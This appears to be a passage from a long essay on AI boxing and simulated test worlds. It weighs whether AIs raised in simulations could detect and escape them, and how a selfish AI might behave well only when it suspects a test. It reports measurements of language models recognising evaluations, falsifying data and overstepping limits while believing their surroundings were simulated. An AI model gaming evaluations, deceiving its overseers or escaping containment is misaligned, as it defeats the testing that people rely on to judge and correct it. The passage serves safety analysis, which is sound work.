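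Cannell asks readers to imagine a genius, such as Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, growing up in a village around 400 BCE. At best, he says, this person becomes a Pythagoras or a Plato, and more probably a farmer or a nobody. He calls the risk that such a mind would escape from a simulation "near epsilon", or almost zero. The agents would lack even the concepts of a computer and a simulation. Their senses would also have developed to suit their own world, so an agent from a cartoon world would find ours as hard to picture as we find a fourth dimension of space.

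The argument is persuasive for one person in one lifetime, but weaker for a society. The people of 400 BCE had no computers, but their descendants built some about 2,400 years later without outside help. A simulated society that could pass on its knowledge for that long might do the same, unless the laws of its world made computing impossible. If the simulation ran fast, this would take less time for its keepers. Containing a population through ignorance therefore requires limiting how long its history runs as well as what it can read. Cannell's typical run is short enough, since it follows one agent from youth to victory.

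The argument also assumes that the AIs are not much more intelligent than humans. Cannell grants in a footnote that a superintelligence with vast computing power could perhaps infer the rough shape of the outer world from one short lifetime. He thinks this would take about as much computation as all of human civilization uses for thinking, so the people running the simulation would notice. He also thinks a well-designed world might reveal too little for the AI to escape except by manipulating people. But he mostly sets the case aside because he expects human-level AI to arrive first. Chalmers was also fairly hopeful about virtual worlds for AIs near the human level, so the two disagree much less than their most quotable sentences suggest.

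### Magic instead of machines

The makers want to know whether a design could invent new technology in our world, but they can't let the agents learn about our technology. Cannell proposes magic as a substitute. A well-made system of magic has hidden rules, and agents have a practical reason to work them out because those who understand them live longer and gain power. Spells can stand in for nuclear weapons or nanotechnology, and resurrection for uploading. The agents can then face the moral choices of a technological age within a single lifetime, even if no one in their world has built a machine.

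In ARIA's virtual worlds, AIs had to work out rules unlike anything on Earth. The worlds show that researchers can use invented laws to measure an AI's ability to make discoveries. But those AIs already knew plenty of real science, so the results don't show how an AI without that background would do.

Cannell imagines simboxes at many levels of detail. The simplest could be a text adventure in which a language model describes the scene to each agent and determines the results of its actions. Others would look like the block-building game Minecraft, and the most elaborate would look like *The Matrix* in a fantasy setting. The designers would also have to give the inhabitants suitable beliefs, since an agent that expects a god to reward kindness may be kind for the sake of the reward.

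The text adventure has a weakness that the essay doesn't discuss. The language model running the world was trained on text from our internet, and any of its descriptions might contain something no villager should know. Cannell also expects language models to help write the worlds, and people to play characters in some of them to guide the first agents. These shortcuts make a simbox cheaper to build, but they also create more ways for knowledge of our world to leak in.

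### Ignorance against usefulness

An AI that knows nothing about us can do very little for us. Spigler (2018), in *The Temporal Singularity*, examined simulated societies meant to be useful. He considered a group of AIs, perhaps no more intelligent than people, living in a simulation that runs faster than real time. If they made progress in computing, people could use it to build faster machines for the simulation, which would speed up the next round of progress. The society might live through thousands or millions of years while little time passed outside. He called the start of such a process the temporal singularity.

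Spigler saw that this plan conflicts with keeping the AIs ignorant. Their science has to work in our world, so they need to know a great deal about it. To deceive them completely, their makers might have to simulate our physical world perfectly, which would take far too much computing power. A cruder simulation might fool the AIs for a time, but they could eventually work out the truth from the knowledge they need for their research. Their makers would then face the usual problems of boxing an AI that knows it is in a box. Spigler thought that deceiving the AIs might not be necessary, but accepted that all the same problems would apply without it.

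The trade-off is worse for some kinds of work than for others. Spigler observes that mathematics, computer science and philosophy may need little contact with the outside world. A simulated society could study prime numbers for centuries without learning that the Earth exists. If it wrote its proofs in a formal language, a program could check them, and the keepers could learn that a theorem was true without reading the proof. Medical research can't be isolated in this way. For work that depends on experiments, Spigler suggests alternating between fast research inside the simulation and laboratory tests outside, then sending the results back in. This would break Cannell's rule that information enters only while the makers are building the world.

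Cannell's simbox avoids the conflict during testing, because nobody asks the agents for anything useful. The conflict returns when the makers take a design that has passed, train it on human knowledge and put it to work in our world, where its safety depends on whether the altruism they measured carries over. Suppose, to invent some figures, that they run 1,000 test worlds, each with a one-in-a-million chance of an escape, and that the winning design has a 5 percent chance of turning out selfish once it has learned about our world. The chance of an escape during testing is then about 0.1 percent, so nearly all the danger comes from the AI that the makers release on purpose.

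### Whether a good score would carry over

Simulations tend to predict well only where people have real data to correct them. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* gives the example of Waymo, whose driving simulator is good because the company has recorded tens of millions of miles on real roads. China, by contrast, can't hold a series of practice invasions to collect data for a simulated war. The article argues against the idea that AIs could become superhuman by practicing in simulations, but the same problem affects tests of character. A simbox is supposed to predict how AIs will treat people once they have the power to do as they like, and nobody has data on that.

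Cannell replies that the exact physics of a simbox don't matter much, because intelligence is not tied to any particular physics. The test has to show whether an AI still cares about others when it no longer needs them, not predict what it will do on a given day. He wants many runs in worlds of increasing complexity, so that the makers can see how altruism changes as a design becomes more capable and project the trend. These runs would be valuable evidence, though more convincing for rejecting bad designs than for certifying good ones. A design that turns tyrannical whenever it gains power in a fantasy kingdom is a poor candidate for release, however little the kingdom resembles Earth.

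His own theory of minds makes certification harder. He writes that what a learning system becomes depends on its goals, its design and, most importantly, the environment it trains in. The makers keep the same design but replace the environment between the last test and the first real use.

An experiment on language models shows how much that can matter. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of the same design and size, changing only the training text about AI. The researchers then described situations to each model and asked it to choose, as an AI assistant, between a good action and a harmful one that would help it gain power or avoid shutdown. They wrote training documents about AIs in similar situations for one set of questions but not for another, to see whether any effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

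| What the model read about AI | Harmful choices, related documents | Harmful choices, no related documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories of AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories of AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The added stories made up about 1 percent of the training text. On the related questions, the same model design made harmful choices between 9 and 51 percent of the time, depending on its training text. Leaving out text about AIs helped, but adding stories about well-behaved AIs helped more. Much of the difference remained after the models were trained to be helpful and safe assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read ordinary web text still made harmful choices 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the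 model that had read about well-behaved AIs.

These were small models answering multiple-choice questions. Cannell has in mind designs with altruism built into their motivation, and their behavior might depend less on what they read. The makers could also raise each design in very different worlds and accept only the designs that turn out well in all of them. But a simbox is safe because the AIs in it lack our knowledge, so the final step of giving a design that knowledge always goes beyond what the makers have tested.

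### The cost of one more run

Cannell argues that simboxes would add little to the cost of developing AI. Suppose a company needs *N* training runs to arrive at a good design. Normally it would do all of them with real-world data. With simboxes, it would do the *N* runs in simulated worlds, then one more with real data. If *N* is 50 and every run costs the same, the extra run adds 2 percent to the cost. Simulating the worlds costs little compared with running the minds, because a simulation can work like a video game and compute only what its inhabitants observe.

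The estimate depends on the runs being alike. If the makers learned only half as much from a run in a fantasy world as from a run on real data, they would need 2*N* + 1 runs, or 101 instead of 50. The last run can also be much larger than the exploratory ones. A company that spends 40 percent of its budget on one full-scale run would pay 40 percent more if it had to do that run both inside and outside the simulation. Cannell assumes that exploratory runs and salaries make up most of the cost. Competing companies might still hesitate to accept a much smaller delay.

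Older doubts that computers would be powerful enough now look weaker. Spigler's middling estimate was that one human-level agent would need 10^16 operations per second, and he assumed that simulating its surroundings would take almost no computing power. Running a hundred agents in real time, or ten at ten times real time, would then need 10^18. He expected the most powerful supercomputer to reach that speed between 2020 and 2040, and one passed it in 2022. His estimate for one agent was very rough, since the figures he cited for a single brain ranged from 10^13 to 10^25. Cannell also used 10^16, but he considered memory the tighter limit and estimated that a brain would need about 10 terabytes.

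Experience may be harder to supply than computation. Today's models learn from text that billions of people wrote for other reasons. Inhabitants of an invented world can't use that text, so their makers must generate all the experience they learn from. Cannell estimates that the training text of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was equivalent to about 5,000 years of human experience. A mind that learned as efficiently as a person would need only a few decades. The simbox is therefore practical for an AI that learns like a child, but far less practical for one that learns like a language model.

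### Models that know less

In 2022 Cannell thought it unlikely that the transformer, the design behind language models, would reach human-level AI in its existing form. Language models have since become the most capable AIs in the world, and the argument about the village genius does not apply to them because they are trained on so much human writing. However, some researchers have begun to train models that know much less, usually for research on history, forecasting or how AI learns. Their work offers some evidence on how hard it is to keep a model ignorant and how much ability it loses as a result.

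*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a language model trained on 260 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. The researchers compared it with a model of the same design, trained with the same amount of computation on text from the modern web. Talkie did worse on average. When they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930, the gap shrank by about half, and the two models did similarly well on basic language and number tasks. Some of the remaining gap may come from computer errors in transcribing old books.

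Models trained on pre-1931 text did poorly at programming. When the researchers gave them examples in the programming language Python and asked for new programs, their only correct answers were single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. This fits Cannell's claim that missing knowledge holds back a capable design, although performance improved slowly with model size.

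The attempt to keep later knowledge out of talkie partly failed. Levine and colleagues filtered the text for anachronisms, but facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War still got into the model. Such facts can come from misdated books, or from modern introductions and footnotes in old ones. Some modern AI tools that could read old print accurately also inserted modern facts. When the team used Anthropic's Claude to judge the model's answers during training, an earlier version of talkie began to answer in numbered lists like those in online articles. The builders of a fantasy world would have no misdated books, but they would have the same trouble with any modern AI that helped them.

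Stricter cutoffs do have a measurable effect. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM, which assigns lower probability to descriptions of events after 1913 than to those of earlier events, while a modern model shows little difference. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) extends the approach to Polish text from before 1918. But all these models would fall far short of the confined minds Cannell wants. A library from 1913 has nothing on digital computers, but it has Shakespeare, a great deal of psychology and thousands of accounts of how people have deceived one another, so an AI that had read it would know a good deal about the people confining it.

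Other researchers filter a single subject out of the training text and try to preserve general knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the subject was dangerous biology, and the strictest filter removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that such filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow kinds of behaviour. A model trained this way still knows about people and computers, so the filtering would do little to prevent an escape. It might make an escape less harmful, lowering *c*, the chance that an escape leads to catastrophe, but leaving *p* about the same.

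The project closest to Cannell's conditions is at Ineffable Intelligence, a company founded by David Silver, and it has a far more ambitious aim. Silver, who played a central part in Google DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero, wants to build a superintelligence that learns from its own experience instead of from human data, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company is valued at $5 billion. In *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver gives a safety argument much like Cannell's, which is that people can use simulations to see how an AI behaves towards others, including less intelligent ones.

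AlphaZero supports one half of the village argument and weakens the other. It became far better than any human at chess and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. It learned nothing about people or computers, because nothing in those games refers to them. An AI that grew up in a much richer simulation might become superhuman at everything its world contained and still know nothing of ours. But to be useful to the company's customers, it would eventually have to learn about our world, and by then it would be far more capable than anyone in Cannell's village.

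## Can a simulated mind tell that it is simulated?

Cannell's plan works only as long as the inhabitants of a simulated world believe it is real. If they stop believing this, they may try to escape. Even if they can't, they may start behaving well because they think someone is watching, and then their makers learn little about their character. Cannell thinks that minds raised in ignorance won't find out. Other writers think a capable mind would, because an artificial world differs from a natural one in ways that its makers can't easily hide.

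### Nothing to compare it with

Cannell argues in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* that his agents would be no more able than we are to discover that they live in a simulation, and in practice much less able, because they would never have heard of computers. He dismisses the idea of agents waking up and hacking their way out as "just bad sci-fi".

A simulated mind may be hindered more by having nothing to compare its world with than by lacking the concept of a computer. We notice that the water in a video game looks wrong because we have seen real water. An agent that had only ever seen the game would call it water and treat the game's shortcuts as laws of nature. Our physics has a maximum speed, and some quantities come only in fixed steps. A few people have suggested that these are a programmer's ways of saving computation. Physicists treat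 them as laws, and nobody has found an observation that settles the matter. Similarly, we would see a missing brain as glaring evidence of a simulation, but Chalmers's simulated AIs would take it as a reason to believe in souls.

Some of Cannell's ways of saving money would create other oddities. Much of a population could consist of characters with no minds of their own, and memories that leaked from one copy of an agent to another could surface as dreams. An agent that dreamed accurately about a life it had never lived would have a real clue that it was simulated. But if magic worked in its world, it would have little reason to suspect a simulation before suspecting magic.

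### Signs of an artificial world

The opposing case comes mostly from a debate about a different plan. According to *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, some AI researchers want to train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this several times. The idea is that the AI would never be sure it had reached the real world, so it might not dare to seize power there. The supplement argues that the AI would know when it had reached the real world, because reality differs from any simulation people could build.

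One clue is whether the AI's world could have produced it. The real world contains computers, companies that train AIs on them, and an evolutionary history that produced the people in those companies. Without a programmer's help, the laws of Minecraft would not produce a mind that could play it.

Reality also contains far more computing power than the AI needs. A computer built inside a simulation can't do more calculation than the outside machine does to simulate it. Suppose 99 percent of the machine's computing power goes into running the minds and 1 percent into the world around them, an invented split that fits Cannell's view that simulating the world takes relatively little computation. All the computers the inhabitants could ever build would then have about a hundredth of the power their own minds use. The makers could hide this limit by slowing the whole simulation whenever the inhabitants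 did heavy calculation, but they would have to wait longer for their results.

A game's laws of nature also look different from real physics. Real physics is simple enough to seem like a complete world on its own, while a game has many special rules and includes an AI that doesn't seem to belong with them. A mind that favors short explanations, as in Solomonoff induction, would suspect that someone designed the rules. Minecraft even contains English text, which is hard to explain without English speakers.

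A superintelligence could also look for signs of simulation in how the world reacted to it. If it made a brilliant stock trade, a billion trades by ordinary people might follow over the next day. Its keepers could easily fake that many trades, but they would struggle to fake the pattern of a whole market's response to a trader far cleverer than they are.

If an AI has lived in several worlds and can see that the latest is much larger and more self-contained than the others, these signs would probably help it recognize reality. An AI that has only lived in one simulated world might not recognize that world as a simulation. To notice that its world can't account for minds, it would need a mature biology or computer science. People before Darwin had no good explanation of their own origin either, and that was poor evidence that they were simulated. To compare the available computing power with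 what a mind needs, the AI would have to build computers. A society with centuries of science might get that far, but an agent with one short life in an ancient village probably wouldn't.

Keepers could in principle interfere with an AI's mind so that it remembered a false result whenever it checked the size of its world. A capable AI that suspected this could make its later thinking depend on the result, so that a false one would cause noticeable problems. The keepers would then have to keep the deception consistent as the AI grew more intelligent. People who understood a mind that well could probably build one they didn't need to deceive.

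### Adding up weak clues

A clue can matter without being conclusive. Under Bayes's rule, an agent multiplies its odds that the world is simulated by the clue's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the clue is in a simulated world than in a natural one. An agent that starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 and finds eight independent clues, each five times more probable in a simulated world, ends with odds of about 391 to 1 that its world is simulated.

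| Clues found | Odds that the world is simulated | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 25 to 1,000 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 625 to 1,000 | 38% |
| 6 | 15,625 to 1,000 | 94% |
| 8 | 390,625 to 1,000 | 99.7% |

A single clue would raise the probability only from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, yet eight of them make the agent nearly certain.

This multiplication is valid only if each clue is still five times as probable in a simulated world after the agent has allowed for the earlier clues. Clues often have a common source. A small world will have an edge, few kinds of animals and short rivers, so an agent that already knows its world is small learns little more from the rivers. Suppose the eight clues form two groups of four, and in each group the first clue multiplies the odds by 5 and the other three by only 1.2 each. Each group then multiplies the odds by 5 × 1.2³, or 8.64, and both together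 by about 75. The agent's probability of being simulated ends up at 7 percent instead of 99.7 percent. If all eight clues followed from a single fact, it would be about 0.5 percent.

The agent may also have no way to estimate the ratios. To judge that an edge is five times more probable in a simulated world, it needs some idea of what natural worlds are like, and it has never seen one. If an edge seems as normal to it as gravity does to us, its ratio for that clue is close to 1. Eight independent clues with a ratio of 1.1 each would only about double the odds. Much of the disagreement between Cannell and the pessimists is about these likelihood ratios. The pessimists are probably right about an AI that has read about physics, computers and video games, because it can estimate the ratios well. Cannell has the better case for an agent that has read nothing written by humans, at least over a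 single lifetime.

His case is weaker on the starting odds. Many societies believed that somebody made the world long before computers existed. The idea comes easily to beings who make things, dream and tell stories. An agent with this belief would still be far from knowing that it lived in a computer, let alone how to leave, but it could already start behaving as if someone were watching.

### When good behaviour pays

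Suppose a selfish agent has a chance to betray others, and believes with probability *q* that the situation is a test. If it is a test, its judges will catch any betrayal and the agent will lose *L*. If it isn't, the agent will get away with the betrayal and gain *G*. Good behaviour brings neither the gain nor the loss. The expected value of betrayal is (1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*, so betrayal pays when

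(1 − *q*)*G* > *qL*

or, after rearranging, when *q* is less than *G* / (*G* + *L*). If the gain and the loss are equal, the agent will betray others whenever it thinks a test is less likely than not. If the loss is nine times the gain, any suspicion above 10 percent keeps it in line. If the gain is nine times the loss, the suspicion has to exceed 90 percent.

Careless judges raise the threshold. If they catch only a fraction *d* of betrayals, and a missed betrayal gains the agent nothing, the threshold becomes *G* / (*G* + *dL*). When the loss is nine times the gain and judges catch one betrayal in ten, the threshold rises from 10 percent to about 53 percent.

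Above the threshold, a selfish agent behaves the same as a kind one, so the test measures prudence. Suppose, using invented figures, that one design in five is selfish and that kind designs pass the test 95 percent of the time. If the selfish designs suspect nothing and pass only 10 percent of the time, a design that passes has a 2.6 percent chance of being selfish. If they suspect a test and pass 90 percent of the time, that chance is 19 percent, so the makers have learned almost nothing from the test.

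The same inequality explains why anyone would want to keep an AI permanently unsure whether it had reached the real world, since an AI that always suspects a test always has a reason to behave. This safeguard is weakest against an AI that could take over the world, which is when people need it most. Such an AI has an enormous *G* and, if the supplement is right, will be nearly certain by then that the world is real. With *q* at one in a million, the loss would have to be about a million times the gain to deter it. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that the AI would have no particular reason to think any remaining simulators cared about humans. They might just as well punish it for sparing us. If those possibilities cancel out, the expected loss is zero, and suspicion doesn't restrain the AI at all.

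A kind agent that believes its surroundings are fake could look worse in a test than it really is. Someone who would never steal from a neighbour may rob a character in a video game, because nobody gets hurt.

### Religions of judgement

Cannell considers beliefs about divine judgement a larger problem for simboxes than escape. In the inequality, an agent that believes in hell faces a very large *L*. If it thinks damnation would be a thousand times worse than a betrayal would be good, believing there is a 0.1 percent chance of a judging god is enough to deter it from betrayal. The makers could search its thoughts to find out why it was kind, but Cannell expects that doing this for almost every important decision may take too many resources.

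The makers therefore have to design the inhabitants' religions. Cannell would prefer worlds in which nobody believes in cosmic judgement, or in which the afterlife simply continues this life. Failing that, the gods could judge people by rules that have little to do with kindness. He cites Aztec religion, in which warriors who died in battle and women who died in childbirth accompanied the sun, while people killed by drowning or lightning went to a separate paradise. He is uneasy because belief in moral judgement after death seems to have arisen in several places and spread widely, but he finds some hope in Confucianism and Greek philosophy. Atheism would suit the makers better, but it came late in our history and may need science, which the makers of a low-tech world are trying to keep out.

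Human believers still commit crimes, so a test would not become worthless because some of the agents were religious. Selection among designs creates a subtler problem. Cannell points out that the agents never see the judges' scores, so they can't learn to please the judges. But the makers keep the designs that score well. If one design tends to produce agents that feel watched, those agents will behave better than equally selfish agents of a more sceptical design, and the makers will prefer it. Over many rounds, the makers could select for fear of judgement when they meant to select for altruism. After its release, an AI with such a design might learn that its judges were engineers who had stopped watching, and so lose its reason to behave well.

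### What language models notice

Nobody has raised a capable AI in a world like Cannell's. The available measurements are of evaluation awareness in language models, which is a model's recognition that people are testing it rather than using it for real.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) measured how well AI models can tell tests from real use. Twelve models read transcripts of both and estimated how likely each transcript was to be a test. The score is the chance that a model gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen test than to a randomly chosen real transcript, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, and the leading commercial models also scored well above chance. Models sometimes disagreed about a set of realistic professional tasks called GDPval. GPT-5.4 more often relied on how realistic the work was, while Claude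 Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave more weight to explicit signs of testing. These scores measure how well models recognize tests when asked, and a model that can do so may not consider the question unprompted.

Researchers measure this habit by counting how often a model remarks that it may be in a test, either to the tester or in the reasoning it writes before acting. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* gives Anthropic's figure for a model from September 2025. The news site Forkast and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) report later figures from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and from OpenAI's simulations of everyday programming work.

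| Model | Setting | Voiced awareness | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's automated tests | about 13% | Transformer |
| GPT-5.5, a test version | Apollo's tests | 43% | Forkast |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Apollo's tests | 16% | Forkast |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's later tests | 27.7% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's later tests | 41.1% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated programming work | 2.8% | OpenAI |
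| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated programming work | 9.6% | OpenAI |

Models do not voice awareness more often with every new release, and the rate depends heavily on the test. GPT-6 Astra did voice awareness more often than its predecessors in the same settings, and its rate in Apollo's tests reached 50.6 percent when it reasoned for as long as it could. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) as finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of awareness.

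These rates make good results hard to interpret. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a roughly 200-fold drop. Apollo, which had three days for its tests, concluded that with so much awareness, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

OpenAI designed its simulated programming work to be harder to recognize. The company took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its programming agent, and had the new models continue the conversations from the same point. A separate language model made up the tools' responses. Another model then compared each continuation with the original and tried to pick out the real one. It picked GPT-6 Astra's version 42.6 percent of the time, not far from the 50 percent expected from guessing. Even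 so, GPT-6 Astra voiced awareness in 9.6 percent of the tasks, compared with 0.76 percent in the original conversations, which came from a mix of models.

GPT-6 Astra received 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour in this simulation than GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was about 57 percent in tasks where neither model said it was being tested, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from Astra recognising the test. But a model can recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic's researchers found patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that were linked to fake or suspicious content and had grown stronger during training. When they suppressed these patterns, the model said it was being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness of being tested explained only part of its good behaviour.

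Awareness of being evaluated can also make behaviour worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, then looked at similar situations in real use of Codex. The models' outputs expressed this awareness in 57 to 84 percent of the test cases and 5 to 24 percent of the real ones. The models respected warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test than in real use.

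The explanation may be what the models thought the test was for. A model succeeded 61 percent of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23 percent of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, presumably because it mistook the warning for one of those instructions. The real cases matched the test only roughly, but according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing models. The selfish agent in the inequality knows exactly what its judges want, but these models often had to guess.

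Models can also mistake reality for a simulation. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises in which it appeared to have internet access. The model acted against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it misbehaved only when it correctly believed it was in a simulation, the results are weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. But according to OpenAI, the institute also warned that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before overstepping their limits. An AI that makes this mistake may do real damage while believing that it can't hurt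 anyone.

### Recognizing a test and discovering a world

A language model that recognizes a test has a much easier task than a mind trying to discover that its world is simulated. The model has read about benchmarks and staged scenarios and has seen an enormous number of real emails, files and error messages, so it only has to decide which of two familiar kinds of situation it is in. The inhabitant of a simbox has no example of a world that it knows to be simulated or natural. The starting odds that the model is being tested are also far higher than 1 to 1,000, because developers test models constantly. An implausible file or an inconsistent response from a tool may be enough to reveal the test.

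A model that recognizes a test has learned the purpose of one situation. It already knows that computers, companies and the Earth exist, and it often has a fair idea of what its judges want. The test may even run on a machine with a real internet connection, so the model could do real damage even though the scenario is fake. An inhabitant that found out its world was simulated would have learned something far more shocking but perhaps less useful, because it would still know nothing about its keepers, what they valued or how to influence them.

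The measurements are therefore strong evidence against using simulated worlds for AIs trained on modern human writing. OpenAI expects that surroundings that seem realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. The measurements are much weaker evidence against Cannell's proposal, because Cannell never wanted to put such AIs in a simbox.

AIs with partial knowledge are harder to judge. One that had read only old books would still know about examinations, Judgement Day and Descartes's deceiving demon. It might also have read Pedro Calderón de la Barca's 1635 play *Life Is a Dream*, in which a king tests his imprisoned son by giving him power for a day, then returns him to his cell and tells him he dreamed it. When rebels later free the prince, he decides to behave well in case he is dreaming again.

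## The view that imperfect containment is worth having

An AI that discovers its world is simulated still has to escape, and its keepers can put other barriers in the way. Some people take a middle position between Cannell and the pessimists. They don't think any single barrier is certain to hold, but they argue that several imperfect ones can make escape much less likely, and that even a box that eventually fails may hold long enough to be useful. Critics answer that the barriers may all fail together, and that a later failure may be worse.

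### Ten barriers that each fail half the time

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, gave a simple version of the argument in 2022. Keepers can combine several protections, such as cutting an AI off from the internet, running it in a simulated world and restricting what it learns. The AI has to get past every barrier to escape. If there are *k* independent barriers and the AI has a chance *b* of passing each one, its chance of passing them all is *b*^*k*. With ten barriers that each fail half the time, that is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1 percent.

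Many weak barriers can together be more reliable than one strong one. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare a single safety technique that fails 1 percent of the time with ten that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the ten fail independently, the chance that they all fail at once is one in ten billion. But the advantage shrinks quickly against a capable AI. One that passes each barrier 90 percent of the time has a 35 percent chance of passing all ten, and it would take 66 such barriers to reduce that chance to 0.1 percent.

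Millidge considered the basic calculation too optimistic, because a smarter AI is better at getting past every barrier. Suppose the keepers don't know how capable their AI is. In this invented example, there is an 80 percent chance that it is weak and passes each barrier 40 percent of the time, and a 20 percent chance that it is strong and passes each one 90 percent of the time. On average, each barrier still fails half the time. But the chance that all ten fail is 7 percent, about 70 times as high as in the basic calculation, and nearly all of it comes from the strong case. An AI that has passed nine barriers is almost certainly strong, so the tenth probably won't stop it either.

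Millidge expected the barriers to be almost perfectly correlated against a superintelligence, but still thought each would have some chance of holding, because even a superintelligence has to guess at defences it has never seen. Millidge also assumed that the AI would get only one attempt, since its keepers would shut it down after a failure and improve their defences. This assumption holds only if they notice the failed attempt. An AI that could make 1,000 independent attempts unobserved, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, would have a 62 percent chance of getting out. Millidge worried less about a sudden breakout than about keepers who keep adjusting an unsafe AI until it passes their tests but is still unsafe.

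### A flaw that opens every barrier

Barriers can also fail together for reasons that have nothing to do with the AI's intelligence. They may rely on the same faulty software, or one engineer may have the authority to switch them all off. A shared flaw of this kind is called a common cause. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that such a flaw exists and opens every barrier, and that otherwise the barriers fail independently, half the time each. With ten barriers, the chance of escape is

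0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5^10 ≈ 0.051

or about 5.1 percent, roughly 50 times the figure without the flaw.

| Number of barriers | Chance of escape, no shared flaw | Chance of escape, 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 52.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 5.0% |

Going from ten barriers to twenty lowers the risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while cutting the chance of a shared flaw from 5 to 1 percent would lower it by four points.

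Protections that look separate may depend on a single condition. The inhabitants of a simbox know nothing about simulations, computers or their keepers, but a few misplaced pages of human writing could end all three kinds of ignorance. The builders of talkie found that unwanted text gets in easily.

Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses among seven alignment techniques, which are methods of giving AIs goals that keep them from doing harm. They listed seven conditions that might make such techniques fail and judged which techniques each condition would affect. Three of the cheapest techniques train an AI on human ratings, on another AI's ratings or on the guidance of a weaker supervisor. All three could fail under the same five conditions, for example if AIs learn early in training to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. Developers who combine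 these three therefore have much less protection than they would if the techniques failed independently.

Other pairs of techniques share fewer failure conditions. One technique has two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, and another alters an AI's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai found only one condition that clearly threatened both, the possibility that an AI might apply its training to new situations in dangerous ways. Their ratings are tentative judgements, and nobody has shown that developers can combine the two techniques in a leading model. They also left out containment, which may fail under different conditions because it doesn't depend on what the AI wants.

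On this view, a less reliable technique can be worth more than a better one if it fails on different occasions. Suppose the keepers already have a barrier that fails 10 percent of the time. If they add a second barrier that fails 5 percent of the time, but only when the first also fails, there is a 5 percent chance that both fail. If they instead add one that fails 30 percent of the time, independently of the first, that chance is 3 percent.

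### Containment that developers would accept

Developers must also be willing to use a barrier. Limiting an AI to a few multiple-choice answers, for instance, would make it far less useful and harder to study. *The AGI Containment Problem* argues that competitive projects would probably reject measures this burdensome, and that less burdensome ones could still reduce the risk while AIs are under development.

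The paper sorts containment by how much it burdens developers. Light containment takes about as much effort as adopting a new software library. Medium containment noticeably slows development or weakens the AI, and heavy containment does so severely. For the research of 2016, the authors thought that anything beyond light containment was unnecessary and unlikely to be widely adopted. They also thought light containment would probably not be enough for AIs that had shown they could improve themselves.

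They want protection early because the first human-level AI may come as a surprise. Researchers might create it in an experiment meant for something narrower, without the precautions they would have taken had they known. Low-overhead containment, used by default in every experiment, would give some protection in this case. Secure software also takes years to mature, so developers who wait until they need it will have to trust new software.

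An invented example shows how much projects' willingness to adopt containment can matter. Suppose that AIs escape from 50 percent of projects with no containment, 20 percent of those with light containment and 1 percent of those with heavy containment. Suppose also that nine projects in ten would accept light containment, only one in ten would accept heavy containment, and the rest would use none. The average risk of escape per project is then 23 percent if the field promotes light containment and 45 percent if it promotes heavy containment. If a law made every project use heavy containment, that would become the better option, with a risk of 1 percent.

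### Four layers of survival

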